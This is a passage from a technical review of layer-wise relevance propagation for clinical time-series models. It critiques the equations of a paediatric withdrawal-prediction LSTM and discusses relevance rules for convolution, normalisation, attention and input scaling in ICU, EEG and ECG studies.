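Nurses check for the syndrome with the Withdrawal Assessment Tool-1 (WAT-1), a 12-point checklist on which a score of 3 or more indicates withdrawal. The model estimates the risk that a child will reach that score in the next four hours. Its input covers the preceding 24 hours, divided into six four-hour periods with 66 features each, so a relevance map has 396 cells. According to the study's *Appendix B*, 30 features summarise six vital signs (for example, the maximum temperature in a period) and 32 describe doses and durations of eight drugs.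 The other four are age, hours on a ventilator, the number of earlier periods, and the number of earlier periods with withdrawal.

Song and colleagues developed the model on 2,100 patients treated between 2012 and 2023 at Children's National Hospital in Washington, and kept 420 of them for testing. The model reached an AUROC of 0.83, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with withdrawal than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. A standard LSTM scored 0.81 and a transformer 0.75. Song and colleagues attribute the small gain over the standard LSTM partly to their model's handling of relevance propagation, but LRP runs after the prediction, so it can't make the prediction more accurate. At a threshold that detects 80% of withdrawal periods, 38% of the alarms are correct.

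They then tested the model on 400 later patients and describe its performance as stable, which is a little generous. At the same sensitivity of 80%, the share of withdrawal-free periods in which it correctly raised no alarm fell from 71% to 59%. Precision held up, at 40%, because withdrawal was more common in the new group.

The prevalence of withdrawal is unclear. The preprint gives 0.23 and 0.34 for the two groups, but its performance tables imply about 18% and 25%. The two sets of figures would agree if the printed ones were ratios of withdrawal periods to other periods. An abstract by Patel and co-workers, on cohorts of the same sizes and years, reports that withdrawal was *less* common in the later group. It also reports an AUROC of 0.87 on the test cohort for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so an LSTM may not be necessary for this task.

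### Following relevance through one memory cell

The backward pass starts from the model's output before calibration, which Song and colleagues identify as the logit. Calibration later adjusts the probability, so the scores don't add up to the risk a doctor would see. The output layer divides the logit's relevance among the memory cells' outputs in proportion to their contributions. Apart from the bias and the stabiliser, this step conserves relevance. The formula always adds the stabiliser to the logit, which is a minor flaw because it moves the denominator towards zero instead of away from it when the logit is negative.

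The larger losses occur inside the LSTM. Take an invented cell whose output has a relevance of 1. Its output gate is 0.8 and its memory is 1.0, made up of 0.6 from the old memory and 0.4 of new content. The new content is an input gate of 0.5 times a candidate of 0.8. The table follows the relevance through the printed formulas and through signal-take-all, the rule that gives a gate nothing and its signal everything:

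| Stage | Printed operation | Printed formulas | Signal-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell output | Start | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Memory | Multiply by output gate × (1 − tanh² of memory) | 0.336 | 1.000 |
| Old memory | Take its 60% share | 0.202 | 0.600 |
| New content | Take its 40% share | 0.134 | 0.400 |
| Candidate | Multiply by input gate | 0.067 | 0.400 |
| Inputs to the candidate | Divide in proportion | 0.067 | 0.400 |

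The printed formulas give the old memory and the inputs a combined relevance of 0.269 out of 1, so 73% is lost. Signal-take-all gives them the full 1.

The first loss comes from the step between the cell's output and its memory. The output is the output gate times tanh(memory), and Song and colleagues multiply the relevance by the derivative of this expression:

R(memory) = R(output) × output gate × (1 − tanh²(memory))

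In the example, this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.336. The gate is always below 1 and the other factor is never above 1, so the step always loses relevance. LRP normally passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* specifies.

The formula isn't gradient times input either, because the relevance of the cell's output already contains both a gradient and an activation. To get gradient times input for the memory, one would have to divide that relevance by the output and multiply it by the memory, which gives 0.55 in the example. The printed formula does neither, so it counts the output gate twice. If the gate falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the cell's output and its contribution to the logit both halve, but the relevance passed to the memory falls to a quarter.

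The next step divides the memory's relevance between old memory and new content in proportion to their values. It conserves relevance except for a small amount that the stabiliser removes or adds.

Song and colleagues' method then loses relevance a second time, because it multiplies the share for new content by the input gate. That share already reflects the gate, since new content is the gate times the candidate. They justify leaving out the gates with the usual argument for signal-take-all, but under that rule the candidate also receives the gate's share, whereas here that share is lost. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also gives LSTM gates no relevance, but its account of conservation allows an exception only for the relevance of biases.

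The last formula divides the candidate's relevance among the current period's measurements and the cells' previous outputs:

share of input j = (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) / Σₖ (zₖ + ε × sign of zₖ)

Here zⱼ is input j's value times its weight. The shares add up to 1, so this step conserves relevance exactly. They add up to 1 because the bias is left out, so the inputs also divide whatever the bias contributed. If the inputs raise a candidate by 0.3 and its bias lowers it by 0.8, the inputs receive relevance for a negative candidate even though they made it less negative.

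The stabiliser doesn't prevent division by zero in this step. With two contributions of 0.5 and −0.5, the added terms are ε and −ε, so the denominator is still zero. The 2017 LSTM paper by Arras and colleagues, which Song and colleagues cite, avoids this by giving the stabiliser the sign of the whole sum. The paper also includes an optional version that shares the bias equally among the inputs and conserves total relevance.

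These calculations test the published equations, which may differ from the code. Song and colleagues wrote their own version of the LSTM to store the gate values for LRP. In the preprint, they offer data on request but do not mention releasing code.

The formulas also omit batch normalisation, which rescales the LSTM's outputs, and the step that passes the old memory's share of relevance back to the previous period's memory. The model's diagram has two LSTM layers, so relevance for a measurement presumably goes through the two lossy steps twice. With the example's values, each layer passes on 17% of the relevance that signal-take-all would, so about 3% remains after both.

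### Could the losses change the findings?

Song and colleagues report that temperature and heart rate had consistently high relevance, and that blood pressure was also influential. Cumulative drug doses and earlier withdrawal had moderate relevance. Recent periods counted more than early ones.

Cells lose different fractions of their relevance, so the loss can distort these comparisons. A uniform loss would change only the scale of the map. Cells with stronger memories lose a larger fraction. With an output gate of 0.8, the step from output to memory keeps 63% of the relevance when the memory is 0.5, but only 6% when it is 2.

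This can reverse the ranking of two variables. Suppose a drug's cumulative dose should receive a relevance of 2.0 through a cell with a memory of 2, and temperature should receive 1.0 through a cell with a memory of 0.5. After this step alone, the dose keeps 0.11 and temperature keeps 0.63. A variable's relevance can also change sign if the variable raises the logit through one cell and lowers it through another. The preprint doesn't show which variables act through which cells, so the losses could have favoured either vital signs or drugs.

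Temperature might also rank highly because the WAT-1 includes an item for a temperature above 37.8 °C in the previous 12 hours (the study's *Appendix A*). When a nurse scores a child during the four hours being predicted, 8 to 12 of those 12 hours fall inside the model's input, so the input can already contain part of the answer. High relevance for temperature would then describe the model correctly but be weak evidence that temperature is an early sign of withdrawal. The overlap would also raise the relevance of the most recent two or three periods.

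How the losses affect the comparison between periods depends on the route relevance takes. If the gates stay constant and relevance travels back only through the memory, every period loses the same fraction and the pattern over time is unaffected. Relevance that travels through the cells' previous outputs goes through both lossy steps again in each period, so early periods look less important than they were.

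The missing formula for the old memory also matters here. If the code multiplies by the forget gate twice, as the printed formula does with the input gate, a gate of 0.8 would leave 11% of the relevance after five periods instead of the correct 33%.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, show that such errors can badly distort a comparison over time. They trained a recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer, and the network classified every sequence correctly. With a rule that passed down more relevance than it received, the scores became extremely large in the early steps. After they normalised the rule to keep the total constant, step 80 stood out clearly. The printed FIR-LSTM formulas have the opposite fault of shrinking relevance, so they would tend to hide early periods.

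Still, the finding about recent periods has some support that doesn't depend on LRP. Song and colleagues retrained the model with different amounts of history:

| Hours of history | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A model given the last 12 hours of data does nearly as well as one given all 24, so the first 12 hours add little. The last four hours alone are clearly not enough. The models were trained separately, however, and the 24-hour model might use the earlier hours even if it could do almost as well without them.

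### The permutation check

To validate the LRP rankings, Song and colleagues shuffled the values of individual features and measured how much the predictions worsened. They chose three features that only rise over time, rather than temperature or heart rate, because a break in a steady trend is easier to interpret. They acknowledge that these were not always the features LRP ranked highest.

| Feature shuffled | Periods shuffled | AUROC |
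|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.83 |
| Duration of midazolam (a sedative) | All | 0.81 |
| Number of earlier periods | All | 0.77 |
| Number of earlier periods | Fifth | 0.80 |
| Earlier periods with withdrawal | All | 0.57 |
| Earlier periods with withdrawal | Fifth | 0.77 |
| Earlier periods with withdrawal | Sixth | 0.63 |

The results show that the model uses all three features and depends heavily on the count of earlier withdrawals. They also agree with LRP in a few comparisons. In the relevance map, the withdrawal count mattered more in the sixth period than in the fifth, and it mattered more than the number of earlier periods.

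The comparison between the fifth and sixth periods is weaker evidence than it seems that the model generally relies more on recent data. The withdrawal count is a running total, so its sixth-period value includes the fifth-period count, and shuffling the fifth value leaves the later total intact. Relying more on the latest total would make sense even for a model that gave equal weight to every hour of temperature readings.

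Shuffling a feature with only "moderate" relevance cut the model's performance to 0.57, close to guessing, which casts doubt on the headline ranking. If temperature and heart rate really matter more, shuffling them should reduce performance at least as much, but it could not fall much further. This doesn't prove that LRP's ranking is wrong. Shuffling a running total creates impossible records, in which the count jumps up and down, and the model's predictions for them may be erratic. Temperature's influence is also spread across five overlapping features.

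The timing of the predictions may explain why the model depends on earlier withdrawal. In the development group, the median time from ventilator removal to a first episode was five hours. The analysis begins at ventilator removal, and each prediction needs 24 hours of data. If those 24 hours must also come after removal, most of the children who develop withdrawal will have had their first episode before the model can make a prediction. The model would then mostly predict whether withdrawal continues or returns, and a child's earlier episodes are an obvious predictor of that.

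The permutation results also can't support the conservation claim, because they measure average performance over many records, whereas conservation concerns the scores for one prediction. A method could lose 90% of the relevance and still rank three features correctly. A direct test of the main finding would be to shuffle all five temperature features together, do the same for heart rate, and compare each drop in performance with the drop from shuffling the withdrawal count. Running signal-take-all on the same trained model would show whether the losses in the printed formulas change the ranking.

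## Convolution, normalisation and attention in time-series models

Many clinical models, such as temporal convolutional networks and transformers, combine data from different hours without gates. A convolution is a weighted sum, so the usual LRP rules apply to it. Layer normalisation and attention rescale signals by amounts that depend on the patient's data. In these layers, a poorly chosen rule can lose nearly all the relevance or create more than the output contains.

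### Two taps over four hours

The simplest causal filter has two weights, or taps, one for the current hour and one for an earlier hour. The gap between them is the dilation. Take an invented network that follows one variable, heart rate in standard deviations above average:

first layer at hour t = ReLU(2 × heart rate at t − heart rate at t − 1)

second layer at hour t = ReLU(first layer at t + first layer at t − 2)

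The dilation is 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second. There are no biases, and values for hours before the start of the table are treated as zero. The table shows the activations for one patient and the LRP-0 scores for two ways of reading out the result.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| First layer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
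| Second layer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | |
| Relevance if the output is the last hour's value | −1 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 6 |
| Relevance if the output is the average over hours | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3 |

Suppose first that the output is the last hour's value, 6. Of this, 5 comes from the first layer at hour 4 and 1 from the first layer at hour 2. The 5 splits into 6 for the heart rate at hour 4 and −1 for hour 3, and the 1 splits into 2 for hour 2 and −1 for hour 1.

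The convolutional filter uses the same weights at every hour, but LRP needs no special rule for this. It treats each use of a weight as a separate connection, and Lauritsen and colleagues sum the relevance messages at each input as in any other network.

The heart rate is the same in the first three hours, but its relevance score changes sign each hour. These signs are correct for LRP-0 because the network computes 2 × hour 4 − hour 3 + 2 × hour 2 − hour 1. A doctor looking only at hour 3 might conclude that a fast pulse is reassuring, when the filter is responding to a rise. The positive-only rule would give 0, 1, 0 and 5, which hides the comparison between neighbouring hours.

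The hours that can affect an output make up its receptive field. For filters with k taps, its length is 1 + (k − 1) × the sum of the dilations. Two-tap filters with dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 therefore cover 16 hours. If such a network takes its output from the last hour of a 24-hour table, its architecture makes the first eight columns of the relevance map exactly zero for every patient, whatever the propagation rule or the trained weights.

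Averaging over time removes this cut-off because every hour reaches at least one of the averaged outputs. LRP divides the relevance of the average among the hourly outputs in proportion to their size, then propagates each share back through that output's receptive field. In the example, the three identical heart rates now score 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25. The scores differ because hour 1 feeds all four outputs and hour 3 feeds only two. If all the weights were positive, averaging would give early hours more relevance for this reason, so averaging alone cannot explain the rising relevance of recent hours in the Danish system.

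### Batch normalisation folds into the weights

Many convolutional networks rescale their activations with batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. Both come from the training data and stay fixed afterwards, so for any new patient the step is linear. One can therefore fold it into the convolution before it:

new weight = s × old weight

new bias = s × (old bias − mean) + learned shift

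Here, s is a learned scale divided by the standard deviation. The folded network makes identical predictions, but its relevance scores may change. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a convolution, and batch normalisation subtracts a mean of 2 and divides by 1. The result is 2. In the folded version, LRP-0 assigns relevance of 3 and 1 to the inputs and −2 to the bias. If relevance instead passes through the normalisation unchanged, the 2 is split between the inputs as 1.5 and 0.5.

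A negative s causes more trouble for rules that favour positive contributions. Before folding, such a rule selects the inputs that raise the convolution's sum, even though they lower the normalised result. After folding, the weights have the correct signs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes folding as the established fix for this kind of inconsistency in convolutional networks. Folding doesn't work for transformers, which use a different normalisation.

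### Why layer normalisation makes relevance disappear

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) takes its mean and variance from the current patient's activations, usually those that represent a single hour:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero in the network itself, so it is not LRP's stabiliser. Ali and colleagues proved what gradient times input does to the total here:

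total relevance below = (1 − variance / (variance + ε)) × total relevance above

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the normalisation. (*AttnLRP* puts the loss at 99%, but the formula gives 99.9999%.) Gradient times input, summed over all inputs, measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion. Here that rate is almost zero, because doubling every activation leaves the normalised values almost unchanged.

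The map can still contain sizeable scores when this happens. For example, activations of 4, 2 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so their normalised values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the prediction is the first normalised value, gradient times input gives scores of 0.41, −0.41 and 0. These scores sum to zero instead of 1.22, and the loss can only be detected by checking the total.

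Ali and colleagues correct this by treating the scaling factor, 1/√(variance + ε), as a constant during the backward pass, which makes LayerNorm a linear step. The scores in the example change to 1.63, −0.41 and 0, which add up to 1.22. The change takes one extra instruction in the code, to stop the software from differentiating the factor. *AttnLRP* later derived the same treatment from deep Taylor decomposition, with zero as the reference point.

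The drawback resembles that of signal-take-all in an LSTM. An extreme activation increases the variance and so shrinks all the other activations in the same hour, but the relevance scores do not reflect this effect. This is a much smaller fault than losing the total relevance. Developers still have to guard against that loss, and *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, includes a safeguard to stop normalisation from "silently zeroing deep relevance".

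### Attention as a weighted sum with movable weights

For hour j, attention computes a weighted average of the hours' representations:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

The weights pᵢⱼ also depend on the data. The network derives a query from hour j and a key from each hour i, and multiplies them to get a match score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. A creatinine result can therefore be part of what the network averages and also affect how much weight its hour receives.

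Gradient times input counts both effects in full, so the total changes. Ali and colleagues give the equation

relevance of the inputs = relevance of the outputs + 2 × Σⱼ Cov(match score, x) × gradient for yⱼ

The covariance is large when the hours with high match scores also have high values, which is likely because both come from the same data.

In a small example, two hours have values of 2 and 0, and the match score is the value times a query of 0.55. The scores are 1.10 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5. The covariance is 0.41, so gradient times input should total 1.5 + 2 × 0.41 = 2.32, which matches the first row below.

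| Method | Hour with value 2 | Query | Absorbed by the softmax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.91 | 0.41 | | 2.32 |
| Attention weights constant | 1.50 | 0 | | 1.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| *Drop in output if set to zero* | *1.50* | *0.50* | | |

(The AttnLRP row adds up to 1.50 before rounding.)

The second row shows Ali and colleagues' fix, which treats the attention weights as constants, like the LayerNorm factor. The attention layer becomes an ordinary weighted sum and conserves relevance, but queries and keys receive no relevance. In the example, the query's score is 0, even though setting the query to zero would make the weights equal and lower the output by 0.5. If a patient's ventilator status mainly determined which earlier hours the model attends to, a relevance map made this way could fail to show that influence.

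### Sending relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP tries to recover that missing part. It first gives half the relevance of each product to the attention weight and half to the value. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax to the match score:

relevance of score i = score i × (relevance of weight i − weight i × total relevance of the weights)

In the example, the weight for the first hour has relevance 0.75, and the formula gives 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.21, which the query and key share equally. The other 0.54 stays in the softmax, which *AttnLRP* treats as having a hidden bias because softmax gives each of N hours a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero.

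Forcing the softmax to conserve relevance can make the explanation useless. A match score of zero may still have a positive weight, and if that weight's relevance goes to the score, the next step divides by a number close to zero. In one example in *AttnLRP*, relevance scores reached a magnitude of about 10¹⁵ with this kind of rule, but stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and the constant-weight method.

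The evidence about which method is more faithful comes from text and photographs, and it conflicts. The deletion tests below use the same kind of gap score as the Mamba tests. Leave-one-out is occlusion applied to one word at a time. Higher numbers are better but are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Attention weights constant | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, film reviews (LLaMA 2) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
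| Deletion, next word in Wikipedia (LLaMA 2) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Deletion, photographs, both with LRP-γ | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| Top-scoring word lies in the answer (Mixtral) | 50% | 96% |
| Deletion, short film reviews (BERT) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Deletion, long film reviews (BERT) | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, short reviews (BERT) | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with leave-one-out, long reviews (BERT) | 0.26 | 0.25 |

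The first four rows come from *AttnLRP* and the rest from You and colleagues. On photographs, the attention rule hardly mattered. Using LRP-γ in the linear layers raised the constant-weight method's score from 2.53 to 6.06, and changing the attention rule then raised it only to 6.19.

Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for judging constant weights, even though the correlations seem to favour them strongly, at least on short reviews. On long reviews, leave-one-out scored only 3.14 in the deletion test, while both LRP methods scored above 6. When several words convey the same thing, removing any one of them changes little. Hourly vital signs are even more repetitive than film reviews, so a pulse reading could look unimportant just because the next hour's reading is almost the same.

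A stronger objection to splitting relevance equally between factors is that the result depends on the order of multiplication. When the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is split this way, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. You et al. confirmed this in two image classifiers without a softmax, which multiplied in different orders but produced identical outputs. The classifiers' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which fixes their order, so the experiment shows a flaw in the rule but not how much it distorts attributions in ordinary transformers.

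Researchers have not settled on whether to hold attention weights constant or propagate relevance through them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes both approaches as current, and *HiLRP* holds the weights constant although it takes many of its other rules from AttnLRP. For clinical use, the choice depends on what the reader needs to know. Holding the weights constant shows what information the model used from each hour. Only a method like AttnLRP can assign any relevance to the findings that led the model to attend to those hours, and in the small example it assigned them too little.

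### When position means time

Since attention ignores order, the simplest transformers add a position vector to each hour's representation before the first layer. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this vector is an input like any other and must receive its share of the relevance. If an hour's measurements contribute 0.6 to a neuron and the position vector contributes 0.4, a relevance of 1 should split into 0.6 and 0.4. Earlier methods for transformers did not assign the 0.4 to the position vector, and the paper proves that this omission breaks conservation at the input.

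Ali and colleagues' conservation check could not have detected this problem because they summed relevance over vectors that already included position. The total came close to the model's output, which confirms the rules for attention and LayerNorm, but not a map that assigns all relevance to the words or measurements.

Many recent language models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Position then affects only the match scores between queries and keys. If relevance propagation treated the attention weights as constants, position would always get zero relevance, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP and collect the position relevance separately at each layer.

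The method, which includes the relevance of position, was tested on language models and image classifiers. For a LLaMA 2 model that classifies film reviews, words were added to an empty text in order of relevance. The error relative to the full text's output was 7.63 with AttnLRP, 6.52 with position included, and 6.79 with position relevance alone. In image tests that removed the least relevant patches first, the method gained about 4 points on average, but it was slightly worse in half the comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first.

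Position accounts for only part of the gains. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance layer by layer, their method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures. The final map adds up only positive relevance, so it does not conserve the total and cannot show that an input lowered the prediction. The theoretical point about conservation does not depend on these results.

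In a patient table, position usually means the hour since admission. If every patient has the same 24 columns, the position vectors are the same for everyone, and their share of the relevance behaves much like that of a bias. This share can still be large, for example if the model has learned that the last few hours matter most. Adding it to the heart rate's score would attribute to heart rate a contribution that comes from position vectors shared by every patient.

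Time stamps are different because they vary between patients. A blood test at three in the morning may mean that a nurse was worried, and a model can learn this from the time without using the result. The relevance assigned to the time stamp then helps explain the prediction. A separate row for time in the relevance map would suit both cases, since it preserves the total relevance without attributing the relevance of a measurement's timing to its value.

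### Attaching rules to single operations

Programmers have to implement all these rules in code, and it is easy to leave some out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early software applied LRP inside attention blocks but not in the layers between them. A programmer usually has to rewrite each new type of model before LRP can run on it.

Lee and Millan Arias try to avoid this with DynamicLRP. Deep-learning software already records every prediction as a computation graph, a list of elementary operations and the connections between them, in order to compute gradients. DynamicLRP attaches a propagation rule to each operation and follows the graph backwards, without changing the model.

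The graph lacks some numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to each term, so the software does not need to store a and b, but LRP cannot divide relevance between them without their values. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, in which the method postpones the division, continues down the graph until it reaches stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then completes the postponed steps.

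Lee and Millan Arias's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound, including Mamba. They measured faithfulness only on images and text. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test, but this is weak evidence about the softmax rule because they skipped the softmax in that test. DynamicLRP was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but used more memory, at 1.6 GB against 0.96 GB. On an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a standard LRP library.

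Supporting an operation also doesn't determine which relevance rule is right for it. Applying the signal-take-all rule to an LSTM requires knowing which of two multiplied numbers is the gate, but the graph records only the multiplication. None of the 15 models was an LSTM or a GRU. A hospital could use such a tool to avoid hand-written formulas that lose relevance, such as the published FIR-LSTM equations, but it would still have to choose a product rule.

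### Transformers tested on patients' data

*XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct clinical test. Its model predicts death in hospital from the first 24 hours in intensive care, using three transformers, one each for hourly charted events, waveform data sampled every three minutes, and up to 512 words of clinical notes. On 4,729 stays, the model reached an AUROC of 0.858. With charted events alone it reached 0.842, compared with 0.841 for a GRU.

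They used Ali and colleagues' two fixes and tested them by removing inputs from least to most relevant. A good ranking keeps the AUROC high for longer. The table shows the average AUROC over the course of the removal:

| Ranking method | Charted events | Clinical notes | Waveform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| LRP without the fixes | 0.767 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.703 |
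| LRP with the fixes | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.708 |

LRP with the fixes is never worse than the alternatives, but the differences are tiny. It beats integrated gradients by 0.003 on charted events, and the fixes make no difference on waveforms. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for this test, and only 121 patients in their test set died.

Ali and colleagues had found larger effects on text and molecules. They added inputs in order of relevance and averaged the probability of the correct class:

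| Data | Gradient times input | Attention fix only | LayerNorm fix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain came from LayerNorm. Li and colleagues suggest that normalisation matters less in their time-series models because these have fewer transformer blocks than their text model. That would fit the small differences, and it suggests that the fixes may help a small clinical model less than they help large language models.

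Li and colleagues write that the scores of all inputs sum to the predicted probability of death, but they report no check of this, and it doesn't follow from their printed equations, which multiply each input by the gradient of the probability. For a patient with a 10% risk, the logit is −2.2 and the probability changes by 0.09 per unit of the logit. So even if every layer conserved relevance, the scores would sum to 0.09 × −2.2 = −0.20 instead of 0.10. The equations also have no term for the position vectors that the model adds to its inputs.

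The individual findings are plausible. Low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted towards a prediction of death, and a perfect score counted against it. "Arrest" had the highest relevance of any word in the notes. These findings are averages over 485 deaths that Li and colleagues describe as test cases, but according to their own table, 364 of them were in the training data. The averages therefore mostly describe patients whose outcomes were used to train the model.

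*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies LRP to large models of electroencephalography (EEG) data. These models typically use temporal convolution to turn short stretches of signal into vectors, then attention to combine them. The paper looks for models that succeed by relying on irrelevant cues, and reports consistent, biologically plausible patterns related to arousal. Such patterns can suggest hypotheses, but their plausibility doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful to the model.

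*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used AttnLRP on several EEG models but got no interpretable maps for two of them, NeuroRVQ and BrainOmni. It used gradient times input for those models instead, because the two methods had produced similar maps for the others. That agreement is weak support for the substitution, since it comes from models where AttnLRP worked. Gradient times input also has known failures at LayerNorm and attention, so the substitute maps need to be tested separately.

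For forecasting models, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies each input by an AttnLRP-style gradient and averages the absolute values over many samples to rank the inputs for the model as a whole. This ranking can't explain a single patient's forecast, and taking absolute values removes the signs that would show whether a measurement raised or lowered the forecast.

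## How scaling, coding and missing values shape a variable's score

LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to each input's value times its weight, so an input of zero gets zero relevance, however large its weight. The person who prepares a patient table chooses what zero means, and that choice sets a reference value for every score in the map.

### The heart rate that counts as zero

Researchers often standardise vital signs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. In an illustration by Ho and colleagues, heart rate has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A heart rate of 100 becomes 0, so its score is 0 whatever its weight w.

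A programmer could rewrite the same model to take heart rate divided by 200 instead:

w × (heart rate − 100) / 20 = 10w × (heart rate / 200) − 5w

The weight becomes 10w and the bias falls by 5w, so every prediction stays the same. But a heart rate of 100 now scores 10w × 0.5 = 5w, and the bias includes −5w. The table also shows a third version, which maps the range 40–200 onto 0–1.

| Scaling | Heart rate coded as zero | Score at 60 | Score at 100 | Score at 140 | Added to the bias |
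|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 100 | −2w | 0 | 2w | 0 |
| Range 40–200 mapped to 0–1 | 40 | w | 3w | 5w | −3w |
| Divided by 200 | 0 | 3w | 5w | 7w | −5w |

If w is positive, a pulse of 60 appears to lower the risk in the first row and raise it in the other two. The arithmetic is correct in all three. In a ReLU network, where LRP-0 equals gradient times input, they all follow one formula:

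score = change in output per beat per minute × (heart rate − heart rate coded as zero)

The scaling affects only the last term.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixels between 0 and 1, then adapted it to pixels between −1 and 0 by changing only the biases of the first layer. Both versions were 98.3% accurate and had the same gradients, yet gradient times input and LRP produced different maps for them. By shifting each pixel by its own amount, they made a checkerboard appear in the maps without changing the predictions. They conclude that a reliable method should be "input invariant", meaning that its explanation should stay the same when a change to the data doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

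It is fair to defend LRP by saying that each map is correct for its own reference. Although nobody would add a checkerboard to real data, standardisation also shifts every input by its own amount, such as 100 for heart rate and perhaps 1.1 for creatinine. A viewer would notice a checkerboard at once, but a doctor looking at a patient's map cannot see these shifts.

The average is also an odd reference in intensive care, because the average patient there is ill. If the average lactate in the training data is above the healthy range, a worrying result at that average can score zero, while a healthy result gets a score for being below it. Ho and colleagues standardise vital signs and laboratory values but scale treatments from 0, for no treatment, to 1, for the largest dose in the data. In an LRP map of these data, zero would mean a value typical of the unit for heart rate, but no drug given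 for dopamine. Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, take logarithms of very skewed variables before standardising them, which moves the reference from the average to the geometric mean.

### Where the signal is nearly flat

Inputs close to zero cause trouble too, as electrocardiograms (ECGs) show. When heart muscle lacks blood, the main sign is often a small shift in the ST segment, a low stretch of the trace between two much taller waves. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained convolutional networks to recognise this condition and three others. They then compared 13 attribution methods by how much positive relevance fell in the part of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines tell doctors to examine. Some of their results for the ST segment were:

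| Scores | Share of relevance in the ST segment | Correlation with signal size |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.6% | 0.73 |
| LRP-αβ | 33.8% | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 47.7% | 0.65 |
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 63.8% | 0.24 |
| Random numbers | 38.1% | 0.00 |
| The signal itself | 35.1% | 1.00 |

The SIGN variant replaces each input's value with its sign, so a small voltage counts as much as a large one. Plain LRP-ε did very well when the diagnostic region contained the tall waves, with 97.0% in the right place for one type of conduction block. Testing it only on that condition would have made it seem better than it is.

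The size of the signal can't be the whole explanation for the 4.6%, although Gumpfer and colleagues blame it. Using the signal itself as the map put 35.1% in the ST segment, and gradient times input put 47.7% there. LRP-ε matches gradient times input in a ReLU network only when the stabiliser is tiny. Here it was half the signal's standard deviation, so it may have absorbed much of the relevance that gradient times input kept.

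The researchers acknowledge that the test measures agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness, since a network could have learned to recognise the condition from another part of the heartbeat. But 4.6% and 63.8% are figures for the same network, so they can't both be good descriptions of how much it relies on the ST segment.

SIGN is a less attractive remedy for vital signs. With standardised heart rates, 101 and 180 would both count as +1 and 99 as −1, so the score would not reflect how abnormal a value is and would change sign at an arbitrary point. The scores would also no longer add up to the output.

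### Special rules for the first layer

Samek and colleagues, who helped develop LRP, have long recommended special rules for the first layer, where inputs can be negative. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives the same advice and calls the inability of LRP-ε to give relevance to zero inputs "an obvious sign of bias".

Montavon and colleagues derived two such rules from deep Taylor decomposition. For inputs that can take any value, they choose the nearest point at which the neuron's sum is zero. The values of the inputs then cancel out of the formula, and each input's share depends only on its squared weight:

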